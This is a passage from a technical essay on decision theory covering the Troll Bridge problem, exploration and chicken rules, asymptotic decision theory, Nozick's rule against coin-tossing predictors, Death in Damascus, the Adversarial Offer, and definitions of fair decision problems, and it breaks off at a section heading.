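Keeping separate records for explored and chosen actions wouldn't solve the problem. The agent would see that explored crossings end badly, but it would have no record of chosen crossings until it chose to cross. It would have to make that first choice without evidence that crossing is good, and a troll could count that as exploration too.

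### A chicken rule that loses a million dollars

An agent may also lose money because of how it explores. Demski found that one of the looser chicken rules, which has the agent take any action whose probability falls below ε, works badly against perfect predictors, for example in the transparent Newcomb problem.

*Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) describes a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent can see into both boxes. The predictor puts the million in the second box only if it predicts that the agent, on seeing the money there, will take just that box. If the predictor is never wrong, the agent sees the million only when it is about to one-box.

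Suppose the agent is willing to one-box and ε is 1 percent. Each time it sees a full box, it takes only that box and becomes more confident that it one-boxes when the box is full. If it estimates this probability with Laplace's rule of succession, which adds one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to the record, its confidence after 99 full boxes is 100/101. The probability it assigns to two-boxing is then 1/101, just below 1 percent, so the chicken rule would make it two-box the next time it saw a full box. The predictor foresees this and leaves the box empty.

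The agent now sees an empty box in every round. It gets no further evidence about what it does with full boxes, so neither its confidence nor the predictor's forecast changes. Demski's argument doesn't depend on Laplace's rule. The agent can see only finitely many full boxes, because if it saw infinitely many, its confidence that it one-boxes would have to approach 100 percent, and the chicken rule keeps it from one-boxing when that confidence is above 99 percent.

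The same rule can save the agent money in XOR Blackmail, because the agent refuses to pay when it is nearly certain that it will pay. Demski calls this reason "bonkers". Suppose disasters happen in one round in 10,000, and the agent pays in at least one round in 100. Letters arrive only when the agent is going to pay or a disaster is coming, and payments are at least 100 times as common as disasters. The agent therefore learns to be more than 99 percent sure that it will pay when it gets a letter, and the chicken rule makes it refuse. But an agent that refuses gets letters only when there is a disaster, which contradicts the assumption that it pays in at least one round in 100, so it must pay less often. In most rounds the blackmailer finds that the agent would refuse, and sends nothing.

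According to Demski, other ways of exploring do only a little better against such predictors.

### Asymptotic decision theory

Asymptotic decision theory (ADT) is a rival design that also uses a logical inductor but has no exploration steps. *Asymptotic Decision Theory (Improved Writeup)* (2018) describes an agent with a finite list of hypotheses called embedders. An embedder is a program that takes an agent as input and outputs that agent's payoff. An embedder for Newcomb's problem, for example, would predict what the agent will do, fill the boxes accordingly and then let the agent choose.

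In each round, ADT first puts itself into every embedder and rejects any whose expected payoff differs from the payoff it expects in reality. It then finds the best strategy for each remaining embedder and follows the one with the highest expected payoff. If the actual payoff falls short, the inductor learns this, and the embedder is less likely to pass the first test next time. ADT therefore tries things out because it is optimistic, without ever taking an action that it considers bad.

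This works well with weak predictors. In Agent Simulates Predictor, the agent gets $1,000 for taking action 2, plus $1,000,000 times the probability a predictor assigns to the agent taking action 1. LIEDT settles on action 2 and earns about $1,000 a round, for the same reason it two-boxes against an equal-power predictor. ADT inserts the strategy "always take action 1" into the whole problem, including the part where the predictor forms its estimate, and finds that the strategy earns the million. If ADT learns to use the right embedder, it takes action 1. According to the writeup, ADT also has a 90 percent chance of refusing to pay in XOR Blackmail.

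The exploration-punishing troll should not stop ADT either. Suppose ADT has two embedders, an optimistic one under which crossing yields +10 and a pessimistic one under which it yields −10. ADT starts with the optimistic embedder, crosses by choice rather than as exploration, and gets +10, so the pessimistic embedder fails the reality check. To stop ADT, a troll would have to punish optimism instead of exploration.

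The list of embedders has to be finite because unlimited optimism can keep ADT repeating a harmful action forever. Suppose a button always gives an electric shock, but there is an endless series of embedders on which the shocks stop after one press, two presses, three presses and so on, and every later press brings a reward. However many shocks ADT has had, on some embedder the next press brings a reward, so ADT keeps pressing.

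ADT also has trouble with copies of itself. In the game of chicken, two drivers head towards each other, and each would like to go straight while the other swerves. In *Where does ADT Go Wrong?*, Demski considers an embedder on which the other driver is an ADT agent that responds to the first driver's strategy. That agent would learn to swerve against "always go straight", so going straight looks excellent. But the real opponent reasons the same way, so both go straight and crash. The 2018 writeup replied that this embedder would fail the reality check after enough crashes. A commenter who had helped to invent ADT then proposed a version of the embedder that would pass. *When EDT=CDT, ADT Does Well*, a follow-up to the writeup, concedes that the agent sometimes runs into itself.

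The writeup also disputes the original ADT paper's theorem that the agent eventually does at least as well as every strategy available to it. The counterexample is a game in which the agent scores 1 point for making the same move as an opponent who copies its probabilities. Always playing left and always playing right both score 1, so the agent as originally defined mixes them half and half, and then matches its opponent only half the time. The commenter who helped invent ADT agreed that the proof contained an error, but thought the theorem might still be true in some form.

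A predictor that targets ADT can make it do much worse. Suppose one of two boxes is shiny and worth $10 in itself, and the predictor foresees which box ADT will take and puts $1,000 in the other. ADT ends up taking each box about half the time and earns about $5 a round. Someone who always took the same box would earn about $500 a round from the same predictor, because it would still be predicting ADT's choices rather than theirs. After each round, ADT can correctly work out that the other box would have paid more, but switching doesn't help because the predictor foresees the switch.

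*When EDT=CDT, ADT Does Well* repairs the design with a stricter check. An embedder must now give about the same payoff for an action whether ADT puts the bare action into it or puts itself in and considers only the cases where it takes that action. Under several further assumptions, ADT's average shortfall relative to the strategy that is best according to the true embedder shrinks to zero.

The repair may remove what made ADT attractive. A commenter on the post knew of no example in which the repaired agent does better than the standard exploring agent. The inductor's own estimates for each action can serve as an embedder, and that embedder always passes the checks. Any other embedder that passes must agree with those estimates about the action it recommends, so its estimate for that action can't exceed the inductor's highest. The commenter also thought the benchmark too weak, because the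 best strategy by that standard takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem when the predictor can't foresee exploration. When Demski first wrote about the crashes, he had suggested checking each embedder against the strategy it ends up recommending, but added that this might just turn ADT into something like the exploring agents it was meant to replace.

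## What happens when a predictor punishes or rewards the use of a coin?

Philosophers were writing about predictors that react to how an agent chooses long before the Troll Bridge problem. When Nozick published Newcomb's problem in 1969, he added in a footnote that the predictor leaves the opaque box empty if it foresees that the agent will consciously randomise. This includes tossing a coin or letting the choice depend on whether the next object one sees is blue.

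The rule specifies how the predictor treats someone who tosses a coin. Without it, this would be unclear, because a predictor who can foresee a decision may still be unable to foresee a coin toss.

### What Nozick's rule does to agents that explore

An agent that explores at random uses at least a little randomness in every round, because it draws a random number to decide whether to explore. A predictor who has read the agent's program knows this and leaves the opaque box empty every time.

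To see the cost, compare Nozick's predictor with one that, like Demski's, fills the opaque box with the probability that the agent gives to one-boxing. Suppose each exploring agent takes its usual option in 99 rounds out of 100 and the other option in the remaining round. The average winnings are:

| Agent | Box filled in proportion to one-boxing | Nozick's rule |
|---|---|---|
| One-boxer, never explores | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
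| One-boxer, explores | $990,010 | $10 |
| Two-boxer, never explores | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Two-boxer, explores | $10,990 | $990 |

Of the four agents, only the two that explore lose money under the rule, whichever theory they follow. The rule also removes the usual advantage of one-boxing for an agent that cannot switch off its exploration step. The opaque box will be empty whatever the agent does, so under both EDT and CDT it should take the extra $1,000. If the agent could remove the step, one-boxing would be worth $1 million again.

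Nozick's predictor is harsher than the troll that punishes exploration, because it penalises the agent even in rounds where the agent acts by choice. A milder predictor might empty the box only in rounds where the agent explores, but it would have to foresee the random draw. A predictor that could do that could presumably foresee the resulting action too, and would not need the rule.

### Death in Damascus

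Other predictors make a coin useful. In Gibbard and Harper's *Death in Damascus* (1978), a man meets Death in Damascus, and Death tells him, "I am coming for you tomorrow." The man flees to Aleppo, but Death finds him there the next day, because their appointment was in Aleppo all along. Gibbard and Harper then suppose the man knows that Death writes a city in his book weeks in advance, based on highly reliable predictions, and that the man will die if and only if he is in that city on the appointed day.

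Let survival be worth 10 and death 0. For EDT the two cities are equally bad, since going to either is strong evidence that the appointment is there. The Alignment Forum's entry on *Death in Damascus* adds that an EDT agent would pick the city where it could spend its last days more comfortably.

CDT has a different difficulty, because its advice depends on where the man thinks the appointment is, and that belief changes as he makes up his mind. If he leans towards Aleppo, he should expect the appointment to be there, so Damascus looks better. Once he leans towards Damascus, Aleppo looks better for the same reason. Neither choice is ratifiable, because neither still looks best when he knows he is going to make it.

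If the man had a coin that Death could not predict, he could let it pick the city and survive half the time. Tossing it would have an expected utility of 5, while any settled decision has one close to 0.

### A coin for sale

In "Dicing with Death" (2014), Arif Ahmed adds a merchant who offers the man a coin toss for a small fee. Death can foresee whether the man will buy the toss but not how the coin will land. Lu reproduces Ahmed's payoffs and his argument that CDT refuses the coin in *On Dicing with Death*.

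Suppose the fee is 1 point, and let x be the probability the man gives to Death's being in Aleppo. By CDT, his options are worth:

```
go to Aleppo:        10(1 - x)
stay in Damascus:    10x
buy the toss:        5 - 1 = 4
```

Under CDT, the values of the two cities always add up to 10, so at least one city is worth 5 or more. The toss is therefore never the best option, whatever the man believes and however small the fee. Under EDT, each city is worth about 0 and the toss is worth 4, so the man should buy the toss. Ahmed concludes that CDT is false, because it implies that the man should face almost certain death to save a small fee.

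Wolfgang Schwarz, a philosopher who calls himself a friend of CDT, replied in a blog post also called *Dicing with death*. He objects that the calculation holds the man's beliefs fixed, when in fact they shift as he deliberates. A causal agent can come to rest only when he is exactly undecided between the cities, and then something other than deliberation has to send him one way or the other. To the man, this process looks just like a coin toss, and it is free. So the two theories' results depend on which process Death can foresee. With a fee of 1, Schwarz's four cases give:

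| What Death can foresee | Causal agent | Evidential agent |
|---|---|---|
| Neither process | 5 | 4 |
| How the coin lands | 5 | 0 |
| How indecision ends | 0 | 4 |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

Ahmed's objection needs the third case, which closely resembles the exploration-punishing bridge. Two men can ride to Aleppo on the same day, one because of a coin toss and the other because of his own wavering. The man who tossed the coin has an even chance of living, while the other is certain to die.

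Schwarz doubts that CDT recommends indecision in that case. An undecided man knows that he will die, so every definite option looks better to him than staying undecided. But none of those options is stable either. If he is sure that he will buy the toss, he no longer expects Death to have foreseen his city, and he could save the fee by riding straight to Aleppo. No option is then acceptable under CDT, which Schwarz admits is awkward. He suggests that CDT might give no verdict here, or might need an extra rule for ranking unstable choices. He says buying the toss would rank first on one natural measure.

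He also tries to weaken the intuition that buying is obviously right by supposing that the buyer must give up both arms. A man who was sure he would make this trade could see that going straight to Aleppo would give him a fair chance of surviving with his arms intact.

*Decision problems without equilibria* (2021), a later post by Schwarz, makes the case harder for his own side. Death now foresees the outcome of indecision every time, but foresees straight decisions only 60 percent of the time. Picking a city gives the man a 40 percent chance of survival, and staying undecided gives him none. But whichever city he picks, he will think the other would have given him a 60 percent chance. Schwarz is not sure what to say about this. In the comments, Dmitri Gallow, who defends a different version of CDT, argues that indecision shouldn't count as an option, because the theory would then both require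 it and forbid it. Schwarz agrees that it isn't an option, but thinks that any theory that can recommend indecision has to take account of predictors who punish it.

Lu also defends CDT by arguing that the story needs to explain how Death can foresee nearly everything the man does but nothing about the coin. Once an explanation is supplied, Lu argues, it is no longer clear that the man should buy, and CDT can reasonably refuse. Levinstein and Soares (2020), in *Cheating Death in Damascus*, instead conclude from Ahmed's case that CDT has too limited an account of what depends on a choice. They propose functional decision theory, on which an agent asks what would follow if its decision procedure gave a different output. They concede that a full statement of this theory needs an account of what would follow from logically impossible suppositions. Eisenstat's counterexample, the ancestor of Troll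 Bridge, showed how hard it is to give such an account.

### Selling boxes to a causal buyer

Death leaves the man no safe option, so a defender of CDT can blame the situation. Oesterheld and Conitzer (2021), in *Extracting Money from Causal Decision Theorists*, therefore looked for a case in which a causal agent could walk away without losing anything but doesn't. In their Adversarial Offer, a seller offers two boxes at $1 each, and the buyer may take one or neither. The day before, the seller predicted what the buyer would do and put $3 in each box she expected him not to take. Both believe her prediction is right with probability 0.75.

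Whichever box the buyer takes has only a 0.25 probability of containing the $3. On average he gets 75 cents for his dollar, so an evidential buyer declines. A causal buyer reasons that the contents are already fixed and that the seller left at most one box empty, so at least one box must have a probability of 0.5 or more of being full. That box is worth at least $1.50 to him, so he buys it. Once he has paid, he believes, as the seller does, that the box is probably empty.

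In a second version, the seller approaches the buyer on Monday, after she has made her prediction, and offers to cancel Tuesday's sale for 20 cents. A causal buyer forecasts his own choice on Tuesday as he would any other event. He expects to buy a box and lose 25 cents on average, so he pays the 20 cents, although he could have turned down both offers and lost nothing.

Both versions assume that the seller can predict any source of randomness the buyer has. If the buyer had an unpredictable one and let it pick his box, he would find the $3 about half the time and gain 50 cents on average. But CDT never gives him a reason to prefer this, because it rates a toss between the boxes as at best equal to buying one outright. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that a buyer who breaks ties alphabetically would never toss. An extra cent in one of the boxes may remove the tie.

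The seller can also punish the buyer for tossing a coin. Under Nozick's rule, she fills neither box if she predicts a toss. This may let the buyer escape, because he may suspect that she predicted a toss, conclude that both boxes are empty, and keep his dollar. She does better to watch him and remove the money if he tosses. Tossing then causes the boxes to be empty, so a causal buyer won't do it. He buys a box without tossing, at the usual loss, and the seller never has to carry out the punishment.

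A causal buyer would have to be perfectly unpredictable to avoid losing money on average, since the seller can adjust the prize to suit any accuracy above one half. If she were right 55 percent of the time, she could put $2.10 in the boxes instead of $3. The buyer would still expect to gain at least 5 cents, but she would make 5.5 cents on average. Most people are at least this predictable. Oesterheld and Conitzer mention an online rock-paper-scissors program that had reportedly played about 2.2 million rounds by October 2020 and won 61 percent more often than it lost. A deterministic computer program is completely predictable to anyone who has its source code.

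Requiring choices to be ratifiable doesn't help a buyer without a coin, because neither buying a box nor declining both is ratifiable. Oesterheld and Conitzer see more promise in a buyer who doesn't settle on one set of probabilities, but considers one on which the first box is probably empty and another on which the second is. He judges each purchase by the set that is worse for it, much as an infra-Bayesian agent judges policies. He then declines both boxes, but still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem, where taking the second box always adds $1,000. They call the Adversarial Offer "a devastating counterexample" to CDT in its usual form.

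The objection is stronger than the complaint that causal agents end up poorer in Newcomb's problem, because agents who follow EDT can end up poorer in other games. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain’t Evidentialists Rich?*, describes a game in which an agent sees how a coin landed and then says "up" or "down". A predictor who knows the agent's strategy, but hasn't seen the coin, tries to guess how it landed. An evidential agent says "up" for heads and "down" for tails, which reveals the result, and averages 42 points. A follower of Gallow's version of CDT always says "up", which reveals nothing about the coin, and averages 127.

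Most of the difference comes from a 400-point prize that an agent can win only after heads, when both agents say "up" anyway. If the prize were below 60, the evidential agent would earn more, although the choice they disagree on would be the same. Weatherson concludes that evidentialists cannot base their case on average earnings. This does not answer Oesterheld and Conitzer's complaint, since their causal buyer does worse than if he had refused to play.

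### Learning when payoffs depend on the policy

Learning programs randomise because their designers built them to, and other people may respond to the habits the programs form. Bell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that randomly chooses each day whether to drive carefully or aggressively. Other drivers don't know which it has chosen, so they treat it the same way every day, and careful driving presumably comes out well. But if a whole fleet drives carefully and everyone knows it, people start cutting the cars off. The random trials would therefore overstate how well careful driving works once other drivers expect it.

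Bell and colleagues' theorem that such learners can settle only on ratifiable policies depends on exploration. In their version of Newcomb's problem, always one-boxing earns 10 and always two-boxing earns 5, but under any fixed policy two-boxing pays 5 more than one-boxing. A learner that never stops trying both options learns this and cannot settle on one-boxing. If a learner stops exploring, the policy it settles on has to meet only a weaker condition, which any policy of always taking the same action meets. A learner that starts by one-boxing and never finds out what two-boxing pays can therefore keep earning 10. The learner that keeps exploring loses half that income, even though no predictor is punishing it for exploring.

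In Death in Damascus, by contrast, the best policy is to choose each city half the time, and this is also the only ratifiable policy. Bell and colleagues assume that Death knows the learner's current probabilities and uses the same ones to choose his city. A learner that goes to the city with the better record 99 percent of the time avoids Death in only about 2 rounds out of 100. It therefore averages about 0.2 points a round, whereas an even mix would earn 5. Its record for the favoured city gets worse until it switches to the other, but Death's probabilities switch too, so the learner never settles on either city.

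Some learners can find the right mix. A softmax learner gives every action some probability and gives more to actions with higher estimated values, so its probabilities shift gradually. Bell and colleagues tested softmax learners in a version where meeting Death in Aleppo is still worth 5. The best policy is then to go to Aleppo two-thirds of the time, and the learners reliably found it if they reduced their randomness slowly enough. But Bell and colleagues also constructed a three-action problem in which an even mix is the only ratifiable policy, and proved that softmax learners of this kind never settle on it.

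Oesterheld and colleagues found a similar role for randomness in a simplified version of the Adversarial Offer. They applied a common standard, which requires a learner's average shortfall relative to the best of a set of simple strategies to shrink to zero. No learner can guarantee this in the simplified offer, but a guarantee becomes possible if the learner has a source of noise independent of the problem.

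The original boxes show why. Suppose the seller is never wrong and the buyer takes a box in each of 100 rounds without using a coin. He finds every box empty and loses $100. The box he didn't take was full each time, so one of the two boxes was full in at least 50 rounds. Going by the recorded contents, buying that box every time would have earned at least $50. If he had chosen with a coin whose flips the seller could not predict, he would have earned about $50. But this standard takes the contents as given, as CDT does. If the buyer had taken the same box every time, the seller would always have left it empty.

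### Separating the coin from the theory

We can test whether a loss comes from randomising or from the theory by holding one fixed and changing the other. Under Nozick's rule, an exploring agent misses the million whichever theory it follows, while a one-boxer who doesn't explore finds it, so the one-boxer's loss comes from randomising alone. In Death in Damascus without a coin, followers of both theories almost certainly die. When the merchant arrives, the theories give different advice, and which does better depends on whether Death can foresee the coin, how the man's indecision will end, or both.

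In the Adversarial Offer, how well an agent does depends on its decision theory, even when both agents explore. Suppose the seller foresees every deliberate choice but no exploration, and sells to simple versions of LICDT and LIEDT that learn from frequencies and explore in 10 rounds out of 100. LICDT learns only from its exploratory purchases. When it explores, the box it currently favours is empty and the other is full, so it keeps switching between them, and its estimates settle at a gain of about 50 cents for each box. It therefore buys in all 90 rounds when it doesn't explore, and loses $1 each time. LIEDT also learns from those losses, so it declines to buy when its averages for both boxes fall below zero, and over time it roughly breaks even.

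## Which decision problems are fair, and can one theory do best on all of them?

A theory's losses count against it only if the problem was fair. Work on agents like those at the bridge has produced two definitions of a fair problem. Benja Fallenstein wrote one for agents that reason by proof, and Demski wrote the other for agents that learn by exploring.

### Equal actions, equal payoffs

Fallenstein treats a decision problem as a program with a slot for an agent, and running the program gives the payoff of the agent in the slot. The problem is extensional if any two agents that take the same action get the same payoff, even if their code differs. An extensional problem therefore amounts to a table with one payoff for each action.

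Newcomb's problem passes this test if it is written as a program that runs the agent once to decide what to put in the opaque box, then again to see which boxes the agent takes. Every one-boxer gets $1,000,000 and every two-boxer gets $1,000, whether the choice came from EDT, habit or a bug. Wells's Bluecomb fails the test because Blue would get $1,001,000 for taking both boxes, while Green gets $1,000 for doing the same.

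Fallenstein also has a stricter condition, provable extensionality, which a problem meets if PA can prove that equal actions bring equal payoffs. PA can always prove this when the program checks only which action the agent takes, not what PA can prove about the agent.

The logical Troll Bridge meets the stricter condition. Its payoff depends on whether the agent crosses and whether PA is consistent, which is a fact of arithmetic and so the same for every agent. If PA is consistent, an agent gets +10 for crossing and 0 for staying, however it made its decision. Eisenstat's original problem, in *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*, is extensional for the same reason.

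Some of the adjusted trolls are harder to classify. One blows up the bridge if the agent crosses even though PA proves that the agent won't. If PA proves only truths, the explosion never happens, so everyone who crosses gets +10. Fallenstein studied essentially this problem and suspected that it was not provably extensional, but had not tried to prove this.

An example with two simple agents settles the question. One always crosses, and the other crosses if PA is consistent and otherwise stays. Since PA is consistent, both cross. But suppose that PA were consistent and also proved the false sentence "PA is inconsistent". Both agents would still cross, but PA would have proved that the second one stays, so the troll would blow up the second agent's bridge but not the first agent's. PA can't prove that the two agents always get the same payoff, because it would have to prove that if it is consistent,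 it doesn't prove its own inconsistency. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, applied to PA with its own consistency added as an axiom, rules out such a proof.

The troll that *Troll Bridge* uses for the probabilistic agent is similar. It blows up the bridge if the agent crosses because the agent gave crossing a probability of 0. An agent that gives probability 0 only to what PA refutes never crosses for that reason unless PA is inconsistent. If PA were inconsistent, the probabilistic agent would be blown up, but a one-line program that just crosses would be safe. So here too the payoffs are in fact equal, but PA can't prove it.

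### Explored and chosen actions

Demski's definition is for agents that face a problem many times and settle into taking each action with some long-run probability. It has two conditions. First, two agents with the same long-run probabilities must expect the same payoff from each action. Second, the payoff for an action must not depend on whether the agent explored it or chose it. Demski added the second condition because an environment that responds to an agent's reasons can punish one decision theory selectively.

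The first demand is looser than extensionality. In the version of Newcomb's problem where the predictor knows only the agent's probability p of one-boxing, taking one box is worth 10p points on average. One-boxing therefore earns an average of 9.5 points for an agent that does it 95 percent of the time, but only 0.5 points for an agent that does it 5 percent of the time. The problem isn't extensional, but Demski's definition allows it because the two agents have different probabilities.

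The exploration-punishing Troll Bridge shows why the second demand is needed. Suppose two agents each play 100 rounds, exploring in 10 and crossing in 95. Both average about 8.9 points per crossing, so this case meets the first demand. But a crossing made by exploring scores −10 and a chosen one scores +10, so the problem fails Demski's test. It isn't extensional either, since two agents can cross in the same round and get different payoffs.

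Assuming that PA proves only truths, the different trolls compare as follows:

| The troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses and | Same payoff for everyone who crosses? | Can PA prove this? | Same payoff for explored and chosen crossings? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PA is inconsistent | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| PA has proved that the agent won't cross | Yes | No | Yes |
| the agent crossed because it gave crossing probability 0 | Yes | No | Yes |
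| the agent crossed by default | No | No | No |
| the agent was exploring | No | No | No |

Demski nevertheless describes the second demand as a sort of "no Troll Bridge" condition. At Troll Bridge, he says, part of the environment is correlated with the machinery that lets the agent have counterfactuals. That is literally true of the troll that watches for exploration. In the logical version, the link is indirect, because the chicken rule takes effect only if PA is inconsistent. The reason for a crossing never changes the payoff of any crossing that actually takes place, so the logical version satisfies the definition as written, and excluding it as unfair would require a stricter definition.

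Demski did not expect this definition to be particularly good, and it counts some odd problems as fair. Suppose Nozick's rule about coins applies to any agent whose probability of one-boxing is strictly between 0 and 1. An exploring agent then finds the opaque box empty in every round, whether it is exploring or choosing, while an agent that always one-boxes finds it full. The problem counts as fair because the payoffs depend only on the action and its probability, yet it penalises exactly the agents that explore. Demski also defines a narrower class of fair problems, in which payoffs vary continuously with the probabilities. That class excludes Nozick's rule, because the opaque box goes from full to empty as soon as the probability of one-boxing drops below 1.

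### Giving the agent a stronger logic

The one-line program that always crosses the logical Troll Bridge gets +10 without special treatment. Crossing is correct because PA is consistent, which the proof-based agent cannot prove. We can give the agent this fact by letting it search for proofs in PA+1, which is PA plus the axiom "PA is consistent".

In PA+1, the troll's rule immediately implies "if the agent crosses, the payoff is +10". The agent finds a proof of this at the first line of its code, crosses, and gets +10.

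The Löbian argument fails for this agent because the troll checks the consistency of PA rather than PA+1. Suppose PA+1 also proved that crossing yields −10. It would then prove that the agent doesn't cross. It would also prove that the agent does cross, because it can verify that the first line of the code succeeds, so PA+1 would be inconsistent. But PA could still be consistent, so the argument can't show that the bridge would explode.

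A new troll can check PA+1 instead. The original proof then works with "PA+1" in place of "PA", and the agent doesn't cross the river. Adding the axiom "PA+1 is consistent" gives a system PA+2 that gets the agent past this troll, but a third troll can check PA+2. Even if one system includes all of these axioms, a troll can check that system too.

If PA proves only truths, every system in the sequence is consistent, so crossing yields +10 and staying yields 0 at every bridge. The trolls differ only in which agents can prove that crossing is safe.

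A designer who trusts PA has good reason to trust PA+1 too, so the stronger axiom is a sensible addition. Demski is dissatisfied with such repairs for proof-based agents in general. He argues that an agent that strongly suspects a more powerful logic is consistent should be able to do nearly as well without trusting it completely. The probabilistic agent was supposed to be able to do this, but it also refused to cross.

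### Fair problems that a chosen theory loses

Each troll in the sequence defeats a particular agent in a problem that is fair by Fallenstein's definition. A writer who posts as drnickbone found simpler problems with the same effect on agents that use timeless decision theory (TDT), a forerunner of functional decision theory. A TDT agent chooses as if it were deciding the output of its algorithm everywhere that algorithm runs.

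In Newcomb's problem, a predictor can easily make TDT lose by leaving the opaque box empty for anyone who uses TDT. drnickbone set this aside as clearly unfair and proposed a version in which the predictor ignores the person choosing. Before the person arrives, the predictor simulates a TDT agent facing the same problem. It puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box if the simulated agent takes only that box, and leaves it empty otherwise.

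A real TDT agent knows that its choice will match the simulated agent's, so it takes one box and gets $1,000,000. A CDT agent takes both boxes and gets $1,001,000. An EDT agent can also work out that the simulated agent took one box, so it takes both too. The problem is extensional, since the contents of the boxes depend on a fixed fact about TDT and not on who is choosing. If the transparent box held nearly a million dollars instead of $1,000, the other agents would earn almost twice as much as the TDT agent.

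A commenter pointed out that if the TDT agent turned itself into a CDT agent beforehand, the simulated agent would do the same. The simulated agent would then take both boxes, so the real agent would find only $1,000.

TDT agents can do worse than CDT agents even when the problem doesn't single out TDT. Suppose the predictor tosses a coin to decide whether to simulate a CDT agent or a TDT agent. The simulated CDT agent takes both boxes and the simulated TDT agent takes one, so the opaque box is full half the time. Real CDT agents average $501,000 and real TDT agents average $500,000, because both groups benefit when the simulated TDT agent takes one box, but only the CDT agents also take the extra $1,000. If the TDT agents took both boxes to catch up, the opaque box would always be empty and both groups would get $1,000.

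As in Death in Damascus, flipping a coin seems to help in at least some of these problems. If a predictor simulates the agent and puts $100 in whichever of two boxes the simulated agent did not take, an agent that chooses with an unpredictable coin gets the money half the time, and no other agent does better.

drnickbone's second problem defeats that strategy. There are ten numbered boxes, one of which holds $1,000,000, and the agent may take one. The predictor runs many simulations of a TDT agent and puts the money in the box that this agent is least likely to take. If several boxes tie for least likely, it uses the one with the lowest number. Ten probabilities that add up to 1 can't all be above one tenth, so the TDT agent has at most a 10 percent chance of winning. Its best policy is to pick a box at random, which earns $100,000 on average. Any other agent can work this out, infer that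 the money is in box 1, and take it. With a hundred boxes, the TDT agent would average only $10,000.

A commenter suggested using a random bit to make each TDT agent one of two variants, one that always takes box 1 and one that always takes box 2. The predictor puts the money in whichever box the simulated variant doesn't take, so each agent has an even chance of being the variant that wins. But the variant the predictor simulates will still lose, and variants that treat each other's choices as unrelated would also stop cooperating with each other in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

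The result in the ten-box problem depends largely on the tie-breaking rule. If the predictor broke ties at random, the money would be equally likely to be in any box, so everyone would have the same one-in-ten chance of getting it. One commenter on Fallenstein's work wondered whether such problems always need an abrupt rule like this, but they don't. Suppose the predictor in the first problem fills the opaque box with probability p, where p is the simulated agent's probability of taking one box. The TDT agent averages $1,000,000 × p + $1,000 × (1 − p), which is highest when p is 1. A CDT agent then gets $1,000 more, as before, even though the predictor's rule has no abrupt change.

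### The general construction

Fallenstein turned drnickbone's idea into a theorem about proof-based theories. For every such theory T, there is a provably extensional problem, which Fallenstein calls "evil", on which T does worse than some very simple agent.

An agent must press one of two buttons, left or right. The program works out which button T presses in this same problem. An agent that presses the same button as T gets 0, and an agent that presses the other one gets +10.

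The definition has exactly one solution, even though T's choice depends on the problem and the problem depends on T's choice. T only searches for proofs about the problem and never runs it, and a theorem of provability logic, which studies statements about what PA can prove, guarantees a unique solution for definitions of this form.

Suppose T is a proof-based agent that considers the left button first. When T itself faces the problem, its choice always matches T's choice, so PA proves that either button pays 0. T therefore presses left and gets 0. Because T presses left, every other agent gets 0 for left and +10 for right, so a program that always presses right gets +10.

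Fallenstein's result covers theories that always settle on a single action. Skalse's two-box problem extends it to theories that permit several actions or allow their followers to randomise. The transparent box holds $1,000, and the opaque box holds $2,000 only if the theory forbids taking it. If the theory permits taking either box, the opaque box is empty. A follower who tosses a fair coin between them then averages $500, while a rival theory that always recommends the transparent box earns its followers $1,000. A follower of the first theory who happens to take the transparent box every time also earns $1,000, but the theory doesn't require that choice.

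The construction still works after some obvious changes to the theory. If the theory's advice depends on the agent's starting beliefs, whoever fills the boxes can use its advice for an agent with those beliefs. Adding an exception for these boxes creates a new theory, which a new pair of boxes will defeat. However, Skalse assumes that the theory always permits at least one action. A theory that accepts only ratifiable choices may permit none, but refined versions always permit at least one.

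Some familiar complaints about Newcomb's problem don't apply to these boxes. Every agent has the same options, so a causal theorist can't say that the winner had better ones. The setup also requires only working out what the theory recommends, not predicting what a person will choose. If nobody can work out what a theory recommends, it is of no use to its followers.

### Did the losing theory make a mistake?

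A defender of the losing theory can say that the winner faced a different problem. Suppose the losing theory recommends the transparent box. A follower who thinks about taking the opaque box has to consider that the theory might permit it, in which case the box would be empty. A follower of a rival theory can take the opaque box without suggesting that the losing theory permits it. So the two agents assign different probabilities to what they would find, even with the same boxes in front of them.

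Skalse distinguishes three ways in which two agents' situations can be equivalent. They are physically equivalent if the same actions have the same consequences, experientially equivalent if the agents make the same observations, and epistemically equivalent if the agents assign the same probability to every proposition. The situations of the two agents at the boxes are physically and experientially equivalent but not epistemically equivalent. If a fair comparison requires all three, the box problem doesn't show that either theory outperforms the other.

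This defence also applies to Newcomb's problem. Suppose an evidential and a causal agent face it, and each knows which theory it follows. Each can predict its own choice and infer what is in the opaque box, so their beliefs differ before they choose. By the defence's standard, they aren't facing the same problem either. An evidential theorist who uses this defence to excuse a loss at Skalse's boxes therefore can't also criticise causal agents who know their own theory for failing to get the million.

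A commenter on Fallenstein's work defended the targeted agent differently, arguing that the rival wins only because it computes for longer. The rival finds the money by working out what the targeted agent does and then acting on the answer. The targeted agent can't do the same, because it can't finish predicting its own choice before making it. On this view, the rival wins because it has information that the targeted agent lacks, not because it is wiser.

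The commenter therefore proposed a weaker standard, under which a good theory must do at least as well as any rival once its agent is told what the rival chose. In the ten-box problem, the TDT agent would learn that its rival took box 1 and could take box 1 too. But the targeted agent fails even this standard in another version of Newcomb's problem, where the predictor simulates it after telling the simulated agent that a CDT agent takes both boxes. If the targeted agent copied the CDT agent, the simulated one would too, and the opaque box would be empty. So the targeted agent takes one box and still finishes $1,000 behind, even though it knows what its rival chose.

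The theory may also have chosen correctly and still earned less. If it recommended the opaque box, its followers would get nothing, so it recommends the transparent box and earns them $1,000, the most it can guarantee. Skalse finds this reasonable, but the rival who takes the opaque box and gets $2,000 surely isn't making a mistake either. The right choice between these two boxes would then depend on which theory the person choosing already follows. Skalse suspects that spelling this out would lead back to the claim that the two agents face different problems.

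Fallenstein makes the disagreement more precise by asking separately what would happen if a different agent took T's place and what would have happened if T had acted differently. In the two-button problem, a different agent could get +10. But if T itself had pressed right, the program would also have calculated T's choice as "right" and T would still have got 0, so T had no better option available.

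### What it takes to do best

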